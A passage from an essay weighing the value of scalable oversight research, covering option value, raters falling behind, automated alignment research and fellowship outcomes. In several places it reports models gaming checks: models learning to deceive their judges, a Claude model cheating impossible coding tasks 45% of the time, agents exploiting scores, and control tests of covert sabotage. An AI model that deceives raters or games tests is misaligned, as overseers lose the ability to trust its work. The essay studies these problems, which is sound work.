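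Moving effort from the last two rows to the first three would be a substantial change of direction and would mostly mean hiring different people. A theorist who proves results about debate may not be especially good at repairing coding tasks, and a lab that wants those repairs can hire an engineer. Funders can move their money more easily than researchers can change their skills, but outside funders can't pay for work on a lab's private training pipeline unless the lab gives someone access to do it.

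## Is it worth having methods ready before human raters fall behind?

Starting early is worthwhile for oversight methods that take years to develop, but much less so for work that AI agents could soon do and a test could score. Improving current training helps users sooner but does little to prepare a lab for when its raters can no longer tell good work from bad. By then, the lab may not have time to invent a method. But researchers who start early risk preparing for the wrong kind of model or spending years on something that agents could later do in weeks.

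### How option value works

Having an oversight method ready can have option value even if no lab ends up using it, just as a fire extinguisher can be worth buying even if the household never has a fire.

Suppose researchers need four years to develop a method, and labs get one year of warning before their raters fall behind. If everyone waits for the warning, labs go without the method for three years. If each of those years does 10 units of harm, an early start saves 30 units in a world where labs need the method. With a 40% chance that they will need it, the expected saving is 12 units. The method may also fail on the models of the day, or labs may ignore it. If there is a 25% chance that it works and they use it, the early start is worth 3 units:

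option value = chance of need × chance that the method works and labs use it × years of delay avoided × harm per year of delay

In this example, labs use the method in only one case out of ten, so in the other nine a sceptic could say afterwards that nobody needed the research. Doing the research would still have been the right choice if the same effort was worth less than 3 units elsewhere.

Starting early avoids a delay equal to the development time minus the warning time. If researchers could develop the method in a year and had at least a year's warning, they could wait for the warning and lose nothing. Starting early would then have no option value, however badly labs needed the method.

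Labs may be late to notice that their raters have fallen behind, though. A rater who misses a mistake can't report it, so a lab finds out only if it has better answers to compare with the rater's. If labs noticed a year after the problem began and started developing a method only then, a method that took four years to develop would arrive five years after the problem began. The early start would then be worth 5 units instead of 3.

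### Early and late effort

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord set out general reasons for working on a distant danger early and for waiting. The main reason to wait is what he called nearsightedness. People see a problem less clearly the further away it is, so they are more likely to work on the wrong part of it. Ten years of technical work on AI safety could lose much of its value if policy turned out to matter more, or if mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Later researchers may also have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

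Other work gains from an early start. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner saves more effort. People who learn a skill early have longer to use it, and early recruits can bring in others. Ord thought such work could be worth ten times as much if done early. He also saw a case for some early technical research, because it can show which problems are real and make a subject respectable enough to attract other scientists.

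Ord also gave serial depth as a reason to start early. Some research has stages that have to follow one another, just as builders can't start on the tenth floor of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth, so adding people at the last minute doesn't help much. He was less sure of this reason than of the others, and the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

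Debate has gone through stages like these, with eight years between OpenAI's proposal and Google DeepMind's training experiment. But for much of that time no model could argue well enough to make such an experiment worthwhile. A team that began in 2022 might have reached the same result at almost the same time, so the gap is poor evidence that debate needed such a long head start.

In 2014 Ord expected most of the danger from AI to lie 25 to 35 years away. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he put the median date for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% chance that it is between 3 and 100 years away. He defined transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if misaligned and that double the pace of scientific and technological progress. He warned against waiting for the uncertainty to resolve, because it probably won't until events are already under way.

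Ord then estimated how much value a slow project loses because it might finish too late. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a five-year project keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. By the same forecast, a three-year project keeps about 90%. Oversight research could lose more, since human raters may fall behind well before AI transforms the world. Ord also thought AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which makes present work more valuable and can outweigh the loss.

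The argument from nearsightedness is weaker now that the danger is closer. In 2014 nobody knew what kind of system people would have to supervise, but researchers can now study models that already outperform specialists on some tasks. Ord's point about later tools has become stronger, however, because the next tool may be an AI agent that does the research itself.

### How far raters have already fallen behind

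The best direct evidence on raters concerns people without specialist knowledge. In the first of two studies on confirmation bias, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants first answered alone, then questioned a GPT-3.5 model they knew was right most of the time, and then answered again.

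Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%. But the model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all its answers. On average, they gave the model's answer a 53% chance of being correct before the conversation and 81% afterwards. They also moved towards wrong answers, though less strongly than towards right ones.

Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers. This helped when the model was wrong but made no clear difference to overall accuracy. In the second study, people checked a model's claims by researching them online, and they became more confident in its answers even when the answers were wrong.

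Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed data from the 2022 sandwiching experiment, in which people helped by a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On general-knowledge questions, participants who talked to the model for longer were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the success could have come from people answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and there are fewer such things as models improve.

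These participants spent about seven minutes on each question and faced an old model, so paid experts might do much better. But nobody had trained the model to win their approval, as RLHF does. A model trained that way can learn to deceive its judge, as Google DeepMind's did. Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which a model argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, which made them less accurate.

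Specialists also make mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from physicists, along with their solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong. When the physicists rechecked their own work, they found subtle errors, and in every such case Astra's answer was correct. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

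A lab that had trained a model on the original solutions would have penalised it for correct answers where those solutions were wrong. The physicists found the errors only because Astra's answer disagreed with the specialist's. If both had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to look for it. Repeating the calculation to check every answer isn't practical, since a typical problem takes a world expert up to a day or so, and Astra solved one for less than $3 on average.

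The physicists could recognise an error once they saw a conflicting answer and knew there might be one. This is somewhat encouraging for oversight research, because AI critics are supposed to give raters the same kind of help. Other fields also have bad answer keys, and other benchmarks have needed correcting. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks and found broken evaluations.

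### Where a program can replace the rater

Chandra and colleagues asked the agents for numbers that a program could compare with the reference solution, so they didn't need people to grade the answers. They decided against an AI judge, which they saw as an extra source of error. After the final runs, they still found that two questions had left some conventions open, so they had to accept more than one answer.

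In mathematics, a proof checker can do more. This program verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem among the open problems AI agents have solved, and OpenAI released a formal proof with its solution. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

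Tests of computer code give weaker protection, because they catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. A capable model may also cheat the test instead of solving the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to do this 45% of the time when Anthropic gave it impossible coding tasks.

No such program exists for work that calls for judgement. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, included some of this work in its November 2026 report. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newer models are getting closer. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the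 bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

| Work | How well people can judge it | What can replace the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Long mathematical proofs | Poorly outside their own field | A proof checker, once someone has confirmed the formal statement |
| Computer programs | Less well as programs get longer | Tests, for the faults that they cover |
| Physics calculations | Specialists' own solutions contain subtle errors | Comparison with an independent answer |
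| Questions on law and medicine | Non-specialists do worse than the model, even with its help | A specialist |
| Designs for new AI tests | METR's staff still find most AI designs lacking | Nothing yet |

So far, raters seem to have fallen furthest behind on work with definite answers, where labs need them least because a program can often check the work. On work that depends on judgement, people often still know better than the model. Labs therefore have some time before models outperform their raters on work that no program can check.

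It is hard to say how much time is left before human raters fall behind, partly because of how METR ran its test. Its own researchers scored the designs, so they would have given a low mark to a design that was better than they could recognise. Models' weaknesses may also be getting harder to detect. In an interview that Wiblin summarised, Ord suggested that models have become better at avoiding mistakes that people can spot, so their answers may be getting vaguer and harder to disprove rather than more accurate.

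### The case for waiting

If AI agents can soon do oversight research themselves, most of the option value of doing it now disappears. Suppose agents cut the development time in the earlier example from four years to three months. If the warning came a year ahead, labs could wait for it and still have the method nine months before they needed it. Funders could spend the money on something else in the meantime.

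The trend in AI capabilities makes this a serious objection. METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models succeeded about half the time on checkable tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. On METR's mostly software tasks, that length has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Another year at the same rate would bring it to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Anthropic's agents have already outperformed human researchers at tuning weak-to-strong training on small models, and at low cost.

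Open-ended research may take longer to automate than these figures suggest. Most of the recent acceleration found in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* came from programming and mathematics, where work is easy to check automatically. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's tasks with data on real work inside two labs. At OpenAI, the tasks that agents could complete with 80% reliability were 33 times shorter than forecast, and at Google they were 41 times shorter.

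At METR's rate of doubling, a 33-fold shortfall amounts to only about 18 months of progress. Naam found that OpenAI's internal figure was growing more slowly than in the forecasts, so the true delay is probably longer. A funder who expected capable research agents in three years instead of one would still have good reason to postpone some projects.

An agent that can do first-rate oversight research is a highly capable model that people have to supervise, so help with the research may arrive at the same time as the need for its results. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith expected AI systems that could escape human control to be capable of alignment research at the level of top experts. He thought developers would probably have such capable systems for at least some time before losing control, but worried that they might have too little time to use them or might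 invest too little in the work. A lab that had waited would have to develop its oversight methods in that short period, with help from agents it didn't yet know how to check.

### Can people check the agents' research?

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argued that automated research could badly mislead people even if the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone. They were concerned about fuzzy research tasks, which lack a clear right answer. Some of these are easy to judge, but the dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much larger one.

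People make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues gave several reasons to expect an agent's mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents also make errors that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. And agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully.

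Even correct papers can together support a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each find no sign that a new model is scheming, and each paper's method has a 30% chance of missing a scheming model. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every method fail, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 10%. Copies of one agent are likely to share such assumptions, and reviewers may not notice.

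In most sciences, later work corrects errors like these. Physicists, for example, gave up the idea that light travels through a medium called the aether after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because a lab might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

Carlsmith was more hopeful, because he thought people could check a large part of alignment research. He distinguished three kinds of work. In the first, the only question is whether a number improved. In the second, which he called normal science, researchers test hypotheses by experiment or check the mathematics. The third, conceptual research, can't be checked in either way, so people just have to think about it, and he thought humanity's record at this was much weaker. He proposed automating the first two kinds early, then using the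 agents to improve oversight and other ways of checking the third.

This is partly an argument for waiting. If agents can run the experiments that improve oversight, people needn't run all of them now. But Carlsmith also thought people have to work out how to evaluate automated research before they can safely depend on it. He doubted, for instance, that AI assistance could let ordinary online workers judge new string theory research.

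He took some comfort that companies face similar difficulties when they automate other valuable work, including research that makes AI more capable, and so will have commercial reasons to solve them. However, the solutions could come too late for alignment, and companies can tolerate errors in other work that would be unacceptable when deciding whether a very powerful model is safe.

### Which oversight research can wait?

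The reply to the case for waiting is weakest when researchers can measure the outcome of the work. If an agent invents a new form of debate, researchers can test it on questions whose answers they keep hidden and see whether the judge becomes more accurate. They don't have to understand how the agent thought of the method or trust its explanation of why the method works. Agents may try to exploit the score, as some of Anthropic's did, but a second set of hidden questions would expose many such tricks.

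Much oversight research consists of comparing two protocols, adjusting the length of critiques or looking for better settings, all on questions with known answers. Agents will probably soon do this faster and more cheaply, so the option value of having people do it now is small. Bowkis and colleagues' strongest points concern the overall judgement that a new model is safe, which most oversight experiments don't require.

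A score on questions with known answers can't show whether a method will work on questions that nobody can answer. Somebody also has to choose the score. People invented PGR and could debate its weaknesses before agents started to optimise it, but agents may later design their own measures. Bowkis and colleagues warned that a hidden flaw in such a measure would affect all the research that relied on it.

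An early start is therefore easiest to justify for work that would let people check the agents later. Bowkis and colleagues suggested two sources of test material: tasks that only specialists can judge, as in sandwiching, and research projects that finished after a model's training data ends, so that researchers know the results but the model wasn't trained on them. Agents can't speed up this preparation much, because specialists would have to grade the tasks and studies of human judges need participants. With the material ready, a lab could test an agent's proposals as soon as they arrived.

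Theory is harder to classify. An agent can produce a formal proof about debate, and a proof checker can verify it. But it is a fuzzy question whether the theorem's assumptions hold for a real model and a real human judge, so people who have already thought hard about those assumptions would be better prepared to review the agent's work.

### Methods for the wrong kind of model

Early work can also fail because AI changes. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord pointed out that neither large language models nor the transformer, the design they depend on, had existed nine years earlier. The longer transformative AI takes to arrive, the more the world will differ from today's, so he advised people who take long timelines seriously to be less enthusiastic about plans that depend on the details of the present.

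The kind of AI that oversight researchers study has already changed once. The researchers who described the problem in 2016 had a cleaning robot in mind. Their description still applies to language models, but a method that relied on the robot's sensors would have been of little use for them. A smaller change can also make a method ineffective, as Anthropic found when a weak-to-strong method that worked on small models made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 4.

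The tasks that need oversight may change as well as the models. Bowkis and colleagues doubted that existing protocols, including debate and recursive reward modelling, would work for judging automated alignment research. The judge of a debate can reject a claim by finding one bad step, but to decide whether a new model is safe, people have to weigh many uncertain results that may share the same weakness. No existing protocol combines such results well. The protocols also assume that a person can correctly judge each small part of a problem, but experts will still disagree about some parts. Splitting up the problem still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

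This criticism is more credible because Geoffrey Irving, one of its authors, co-invented debate. It also limits the argument against waiting. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, labs will need better oversight before they can rely on automated research, but the protocols that people have spent years developing may not provide it.

The calculation can include this risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a change in AI makes a method useless, which the 25% chance of success in the earlier example ignored. After four years, the method has about a 41% chance of still being useful, so the option value falls from 3 units to about 1.2. For a method that takes one year, the chance is 80%, but a quick method also gains less from an early start.

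Knowledge about people should last longer than methods for particular models. The exact scores in the confirmation bias study are specific to GPT-3.5, but people will still tend to trust a confident expert when the models have changed. Tasks that specialists have graded also remain somewhat useful, as long as models haven't seen the answers in training and the tasks are still hard enough to test them. A debate protocol finely tuned for a 2026 model is much less likely to be useful in 2030.

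## Does the research pay off by training researchers?

Oversight projects train researchers, some of whom now work at frontier labs. But projects on other safety topics would probably have trained most of them equally well, so this benefit is a weak reason to prefer scalable oversight. Training also takes time from senior researchers, who are scarcer than newcomers.

Suppose a newcomer spends three months testing a debate protocol that no lab ever uses. She learns to design an experiment, run models and notice when a good result comes from a bug. She also finishes with a paper and a supervisor who can recommend her, and a lab, government institute or university may hire her for other work. In the sceptics' inequality, this is part of R, the benefit that research brings whether or not labs adopt it.

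### What fellowships report

The best data come from fellowships, which pair newcomers with experienced mentors for a few months. MATS, the largest in AI safety, had 446 alumni after three and a half years, and each additional fellow cost $40,800, according to Ryan Kidd, who answered donors' questions on its behalf. That cost is probably rising. For early 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for computing, so a technical fellow who used the full allowance for 12 weeks would cost about $62,000 before housing, meals and travel.

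The Anthropic Fellows Program started as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and Anthropic says more than 200 have now taken part. It lasts four months and provides each fellow with about $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows also receive a stipend of $3,850 a week, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Together, the stipend and computing come to roughly $127,000 per fellow.

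Clay gathered a wider sample in *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, using the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS.

| Source | People covered | Cost per fellow | Later work | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 446 alumni | $40,800 | 80% of those who finished before 2025 work on AI safety | MATS's own figures |
| Anthropic Fellows | Over 200 | About $127,000 | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic | Anthropic's own figures |
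| Clay | 647 alumni | Not covered | About 80% work in AI safety | LinkedIn profiles, AI tools and quick personal judgements |

Clay described his 80% figure as a rough indication. He estimated that only a third to a half of alumni mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it. He also found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, so two programmes can both count the same person as a success. Some people who stay in AI don't work on safety, and he put the share at frontier labs outside the safety teams at about 4.5%.

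Publication is a less demanding measure. Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship. In an earlier call for applications, due in January 2026, Anthropic said that over 80% of previous fellows had produced papers. The programme has grown quickly, so the drop may only mean that recent fellows haven't finished writing.

### Would they have become researchers anyway?

None of these figures shows how many people became safety researchers because of a fellowship. Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist, examined 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Programmes that discussed their counterfactual value had only asked participants about it.

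Selection could explain much of the success of MATS alumni. According to MATS's analysis of its admissions, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers. People who get through such a process probably had good prospects already. In one MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests many were determined to enter the field.

According to Thomas-Walters, a fellowship adds a researcher to the field only if the person would not otherwise have entered it and nobody equally good would have filled the job. An example with invented shares shows how much these conditions affect the cost per added researcher. Suppose 100 fellows cost $40,800 each and 80 of them go on to work in AI safety, at a cost of $51,000 per person. If 48 of the 80 would have done so anyway, the fellowship added 32 people, at about $128,000 each. If half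 of those 32 took jobs that equally good candidates would have filled, it added only 16, at $255,000 each. Even this would be cheap for someone who goes on to do years of useful work, since a lab researcher probably costs at least $500,000 a year.

A fellowship can also bring people into the field sooner than they would otherwise have entered it. A MATS representative, replying to Thomas-Walters, said the programme's main goal was to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible. In an earlier MATS survey of alumni, 10% said the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. These are participants' own guesses, and fewer than half of the alumni answered.

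Programmes could get better evidence without randomising anyone. Thomas-Walters suggested comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, and checking 18 months later who works full time on AI safety. The two groups should be similar, because application scores predict performance poorly. In three MATS cohorts, the information in applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. An organiser of another programme objected that the comparison would miss the few exceptional people who account for most of the impact. When another commenter raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to find a safety job without a fellowship.

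MATS says in a 2026 job advertisement, *Impact Analyst*, that its understanding of its impact is "still more qualitative than it should be". The analyst would estimate the value of an additional fellow.

### How many fellows work on scalable oversight?

Few fellowship projects seem to be about scalable oversight, though programmes' categories make them hard to count. MATS's project list for summer 2025 has 21 posters under "Oversight & Control", but only about three fit the definition used here. One used formal methods to check programs, one used weak supervisors to train stronger models that might be sabotaging the task, and one tried to get truthful answers from models without human labels. Many of the others studied how to monitor models for scheming or how models hide their reasoning.

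In winter 2026, 13 of the 54 posters that MATS summarised were in the same category. If the mix was similar, about two of the 54 (3%) were on scalable oversight, compared with 7% of AI safety papers at the main machine learning conferences. MATS supports about 200 fellows a year, so 3–7% would be six to 14 people. That is a useful number of recruits for a field of perhaps 30 to 90 people, but the great majority of fellows would still learn to do safety research by working on other topics.

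### From oversight projects to frontier labs

Akbir Khan's career is a good example of what supporters have in mind. In October 2023 he was an independent researcher, and ARM Fund's *Akbir Khan* records a $55,000 grant for computing power to run debate experiments. The resulting work included a paper by Khan and colleagues, including the MATS fellows John Hughes and Dan Valentine, that tested whether weaker models could judge stronger ones that had information the judges lacked. According to MATS's *Akbir Khan*, the debate work won a best paper award at ICML 2024, and Khan now works at Anthropic and is still interested in scalable oversight. He is also now a MATS mentor, so he can train others.

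Khan's case does not clearly show that unused research produces useful researchers. No lab is known to have trained a released model with debate, but Khan had shown his ability before he received the grant. The fund described him as one of the first people to get positive results from debate with language models. He was also studying for a doctorate at University College London, and might well have reached a frontier lab through another project.

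Victor Gillioz and Ariana Azarbal, two fellows from summer 2025, worked on a method that came closer to production. They presented posters on recontextualization, which reduces reward hacking by training a model on prompts that encourage it to cheat. Both also worked with Wichers on inoculation prompting, the closely related technique that Anthropic soon used for Claude Opus 4.6. Like inoculation prompting, their projects were scalable oversight only in a loose sense. The method would also have made these projects valuable even if neither fellow had learned anything.

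A third project may have been useful to a lab as a warning. Lennie Wells and Joan Velja gave a talk at the winter 2026 MATS symposium on building an empirical science of debate. Wells is presumably the lead author of the study in which a critic trained on a Qwen model learned to win with spurious objections. Google DeepMind researchers discussed that result when they reported their own more successful debate training.

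These cases show that people can take this route, but not how often they do, because fellows whose oversight projects led to nothing further are much harder to find.

### The shortage of mentors

In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. He found that many talented juniors wanted to enter AI safety, but organisations lacked senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so organisations prefer to hire people who already work independently. They also rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust, which helps explain why a fellowship can be useful even to someone who learns little from it.

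In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Żurek reached a similar conclusion from about three years of published material. She expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026, though many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. She found research managers especially scarce and noted that a good manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. If juniors are plentiful and supervisors are scarce, training one more junior adds less to the field than one would expect from the placement figures.

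The shortage also makes mentors' time part of the cost. MATS mentors volunteer, so the $40,800 doesn't include it. Suppose a mentor spends three hours a week with each fellow for 12 weeks, or 36 hours per fellow. If a senior lab researcher costs $500,000 to $1 million a year, those hours cost roughly $10,000 to $20,000. The time could be worth much more to the lab, because it can't easily hire someone else with the same experience. A mentor with four fellows would give up 12 hours a week that could otherwise go into research.

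An oversight project that no lab uses can therefore waste some of a mentor's time, even if the fellow costs little to fund. This happens when the same mentor could have supervised a project that trained the fellow equally well and also fixed a fault in current models. But a specialist in debate may supervise a debate project much better than a project on the inner workings of models, and moving every fellow out of scalable oversight would leave that specialist's experience unused.

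Training through research also prepares people better for some jobs than for others. Teichman found that frontier labs separate safety research from the work of putting safety measures into production. The production jobs require senior software engineering skills, and labs mostly fill them from existing staff. A fellow who has run debate experiments on open models would still have a lot to learn before changing how Gemini is trained.

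AI agents may further reduce the value of training juniors. Teichman's interviewees expected less demand for junior technical work within two to five years, and more for people who can choose good research directions and check what agents produce. A project that mostly involves adjusting debate settings teaches skills that agents are taking over. A fellow who has to decide whether an experiment's results apply to human judges gets practice that should stay useful longer.

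### Do other projects train people equally well?

Training is a reason to favour scalable oversight only if oversight projects provide some training that other projects don't. In the first example of the sceptics' inequality, oversight research was worth 3 units, including 1 from side benefits, and the alternative was worth 5. Suppose the whole side benefit is training, and the 5 units leave out any training that the alternative provides. If the alternative trains people 80% as well, its total rises to 5.8 units. Oversight research's training is then worth only 0.2 units more than the alternative's, and oversight research is still worth 2.8 units less overall.

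Much of what fellows gain doesn't seem specific to their research topic. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025 about how the programme had helped them, 32 of 123 respondents mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The survey probably overrepresents successful alumni, but a reference or a strong CV doesn't depend much on whether the project was about debate or another topic.

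Recruitment suggests the same. One large MATS stream covers scalable oversight, AI control, model internals and several other areas, and matches fellows to projects only after admitting them. Its fellows often go on to Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. Anthropic's programme also lists scalable oversight among its research areas, but none of its example projects is about it. One fellow working outside scalable oversight developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreak from only a few observed attacks, and the work became a key part of Anthropic's safeguards.

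Topics do differ in the people they attract. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026) examined which applicants mentors chose to rank for summer 2026. For interpretability, mathematics was the best predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 1.16, compared with 0.09 for software engineering. For control and oversight, the best predictors were software engineering (0.49) and soft skills (0.46), while mathematics had a coefficient of 0.15. These figures measure what mentors looked for rather than what fellows learned, and they don't separate oversight from control. Still, programming and working well with others are highly transferable skills.

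Researchers also learn skills more specific to oversight, such as running experiments with human judges, training models against each other and noticing when a critic has started to fool its judge. Labs that use AI graders need people who understand such failures, so these skills can be useful even if no lab adopts debate. If a lab does adopt it, experienced people could get it working sooner. But that benefit is already part of the method's option value, so counting it as training too would count it twice.

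Scalable oversight may also attract people whom other safety work would not. Debate has close links to complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A theorist who would enjoy proving what debate rewards may have no interest in repairing coding tasks. If that theorist would otherwise work outside AI safety, hiring them takes little from other safety research besides money and a mentor's time. Nobody has published a count of such recruits, and they are probably a small minority of the people who train on oversight projects.

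## Estimating the opportunity cost

Nobody seems to have published a direct estimate of how much good scalable oversight research does compared with its best alternative. The closest is a 2025 survey in which experts placed debate in the middle of a long list of research areas and most other oversight methods lower. A rough calculation is still possible, but its result depends mainly on how likely labs are to adopt the research and how much they would gain from it, and there is little evidence about either.

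### How experts rank the methods

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) compared 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the fields they knew and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements about each area. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score and ranked the 76 areas with enough ratings.

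| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 |
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 32 |
| Better ways to learn what people want | 3.60 | 3.67 | 13.20 | 43 |
| Iterated amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.89 | 47 |
| Recursive reward modelling | 3.22 | 3.13 | 10.07 | 63 |
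| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 | 69 |

The last five rows are the survey's scalable oversight category. An area that everyone rated as neutral would score 9, so AI feedback scored slightly below neutral. Most of the top ten areas concern tests for dangerous capabilities.

The survey's summary nevertheless advises funders to support "scalable oversight tools" within two years. This presumably refers to tools that monitor what AI agents do, which need not supply a training signal.

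The low rank of the oversight methods doesn't mean that experts preferred the sceptics' alternative. The seven areas in the survey's separate category for training and fine-tuning methods had an average promise score of 12.4, compared with 11.8 for the five oversight areas. Only four or five people rated each training area, so the difference means nothing. AI feedback, the oversight method closest to what labs already do, had the lowest promise score of the five. Respondents may have thought labs would pay for it anyway, but they also gave it the lowest score for importance.

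More seriously for the question of waste, the importance statement assumes that somebody implements the solutions. A respondent who was certain that no lab would ever train with debate could still have given debate a 5. The survey therefore doesn't measure the risk of non-adoption, which is what sceptics worry about most.

Small samples also make the exact ranks unreliable. Ten people rated debate, and if one of them had raised both scores by a point, debate would have moved from 32nd to 28th. O'Brien and colleagues invited many people who had published papers in each area, so some respondents probably rated their own field, but this is impossible to check because the survey was anonymous. The replies also predate Google DeepMind's successful debate training by more than a year.

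The scores also don't measure how much good each area would do. The top area's promise score is about 4.6 times the bottom one's. Because the score multiplies two five-point scales, that ratio can't exceed 25, so this method couldn't show that one project is worth 1,000 times as much as another.

### Models of cost-effectiveness

The most detailed public cost-effectiveness models in AI safety cover programmes that bring people into the field. A safety non-profit commissioned them to help it choose between projects such as prizes, workshops and student courses. The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One unit is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability on adversarial robustness, which is about making AI systems resist attacks. A professor's year counts as ten units, and an engineer's or doctoral student's as a tenth of a unit. The models then multiply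 by the relevance of the person's topic. For example, research on trojans, which are hidden triggers that make an AI system misbehave, counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness.

The results vary enormously:

| Programme | Cost | Research years | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a machine learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
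| One year of a talented scientist's work on trojans | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Atlas, a programme for students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

The social event appears about 6,000 times as cost-effective as Atlas. A reader who examined the code found that this figure depends on each guest producing about half an extra year of research because of the event, which surprised the reader. The modellers warned against taking the numbers out of context.

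None of these programmes is about scalable oversight, so applying the models to it would require choosing a value for its relevance. If oversight is as relevant as trojans, the scientist in the table would produce 84 research years by working on it. With a relevance of 1 the figure would be about 8, and with 100 it would be 840. But we wanted to find out how relevant oversight research is compared with other safety research, and the models need that as an input, so they can't answer the question. The modellers acknowledged that results could differ more than a thousandfold between two plausible views about relevance.

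They also assumed that research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, because the first people in a small field can influence everyone who joins later. This favours starting early, since one year of research now is then worth about six years of research eight years from now. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, perhaps because better models will be available to study, one year now is worth only 0.23 years of research eight years from now. The second assumption seems closer to the truth for oversight work that AI agents could soon do.

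Private estimates may exist. In the forum discussion *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025), someone from Longview Philanthropy said the organization uses cost-effectiveness estimates when it advises large donors on AI safety. GiveWell is a charity evaluator known for publishing such estimates for global health.

### What funders prioritise

Funders' choices roughly show what they believe but don't quantify it. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to its call for technical safety proposals, describes 21 research areas and stars eight as favourites. Scalable oversight is not one of the 21, although an unstarred area covers how models trick human raters. Debate and AI critiques appear only under control evaluations, which test whether an AI system could sabotage its developers without getting caught. One suggested project is to run such a test on existing oversight protocols.

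In the discussion under the call, a commenter, probably Rohin Shah, objected that this test would miss the purpose of scalable oversight. A control evaluation replaces the model with a hostile one, while scalable oversight is supposed to train a model that isn't hostile. The commenter conceded that training with oversight methods would produce fewer papers for the money.

A year later the same funder gave $160 million to Resolution, which is led by debate's co-inventor, Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists this grant alongside more than $70 million over two years for the AI control researchers at Redwood Research. This is some evidence that the funder now thinks more highly of oversight research than its 2025 list implied, though limited, because Resolution also has other lines of research. The views of the other large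 funders are even less clear, since the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* briefly describes the aims of 11 funders and mentions scalable oversight for none of them.

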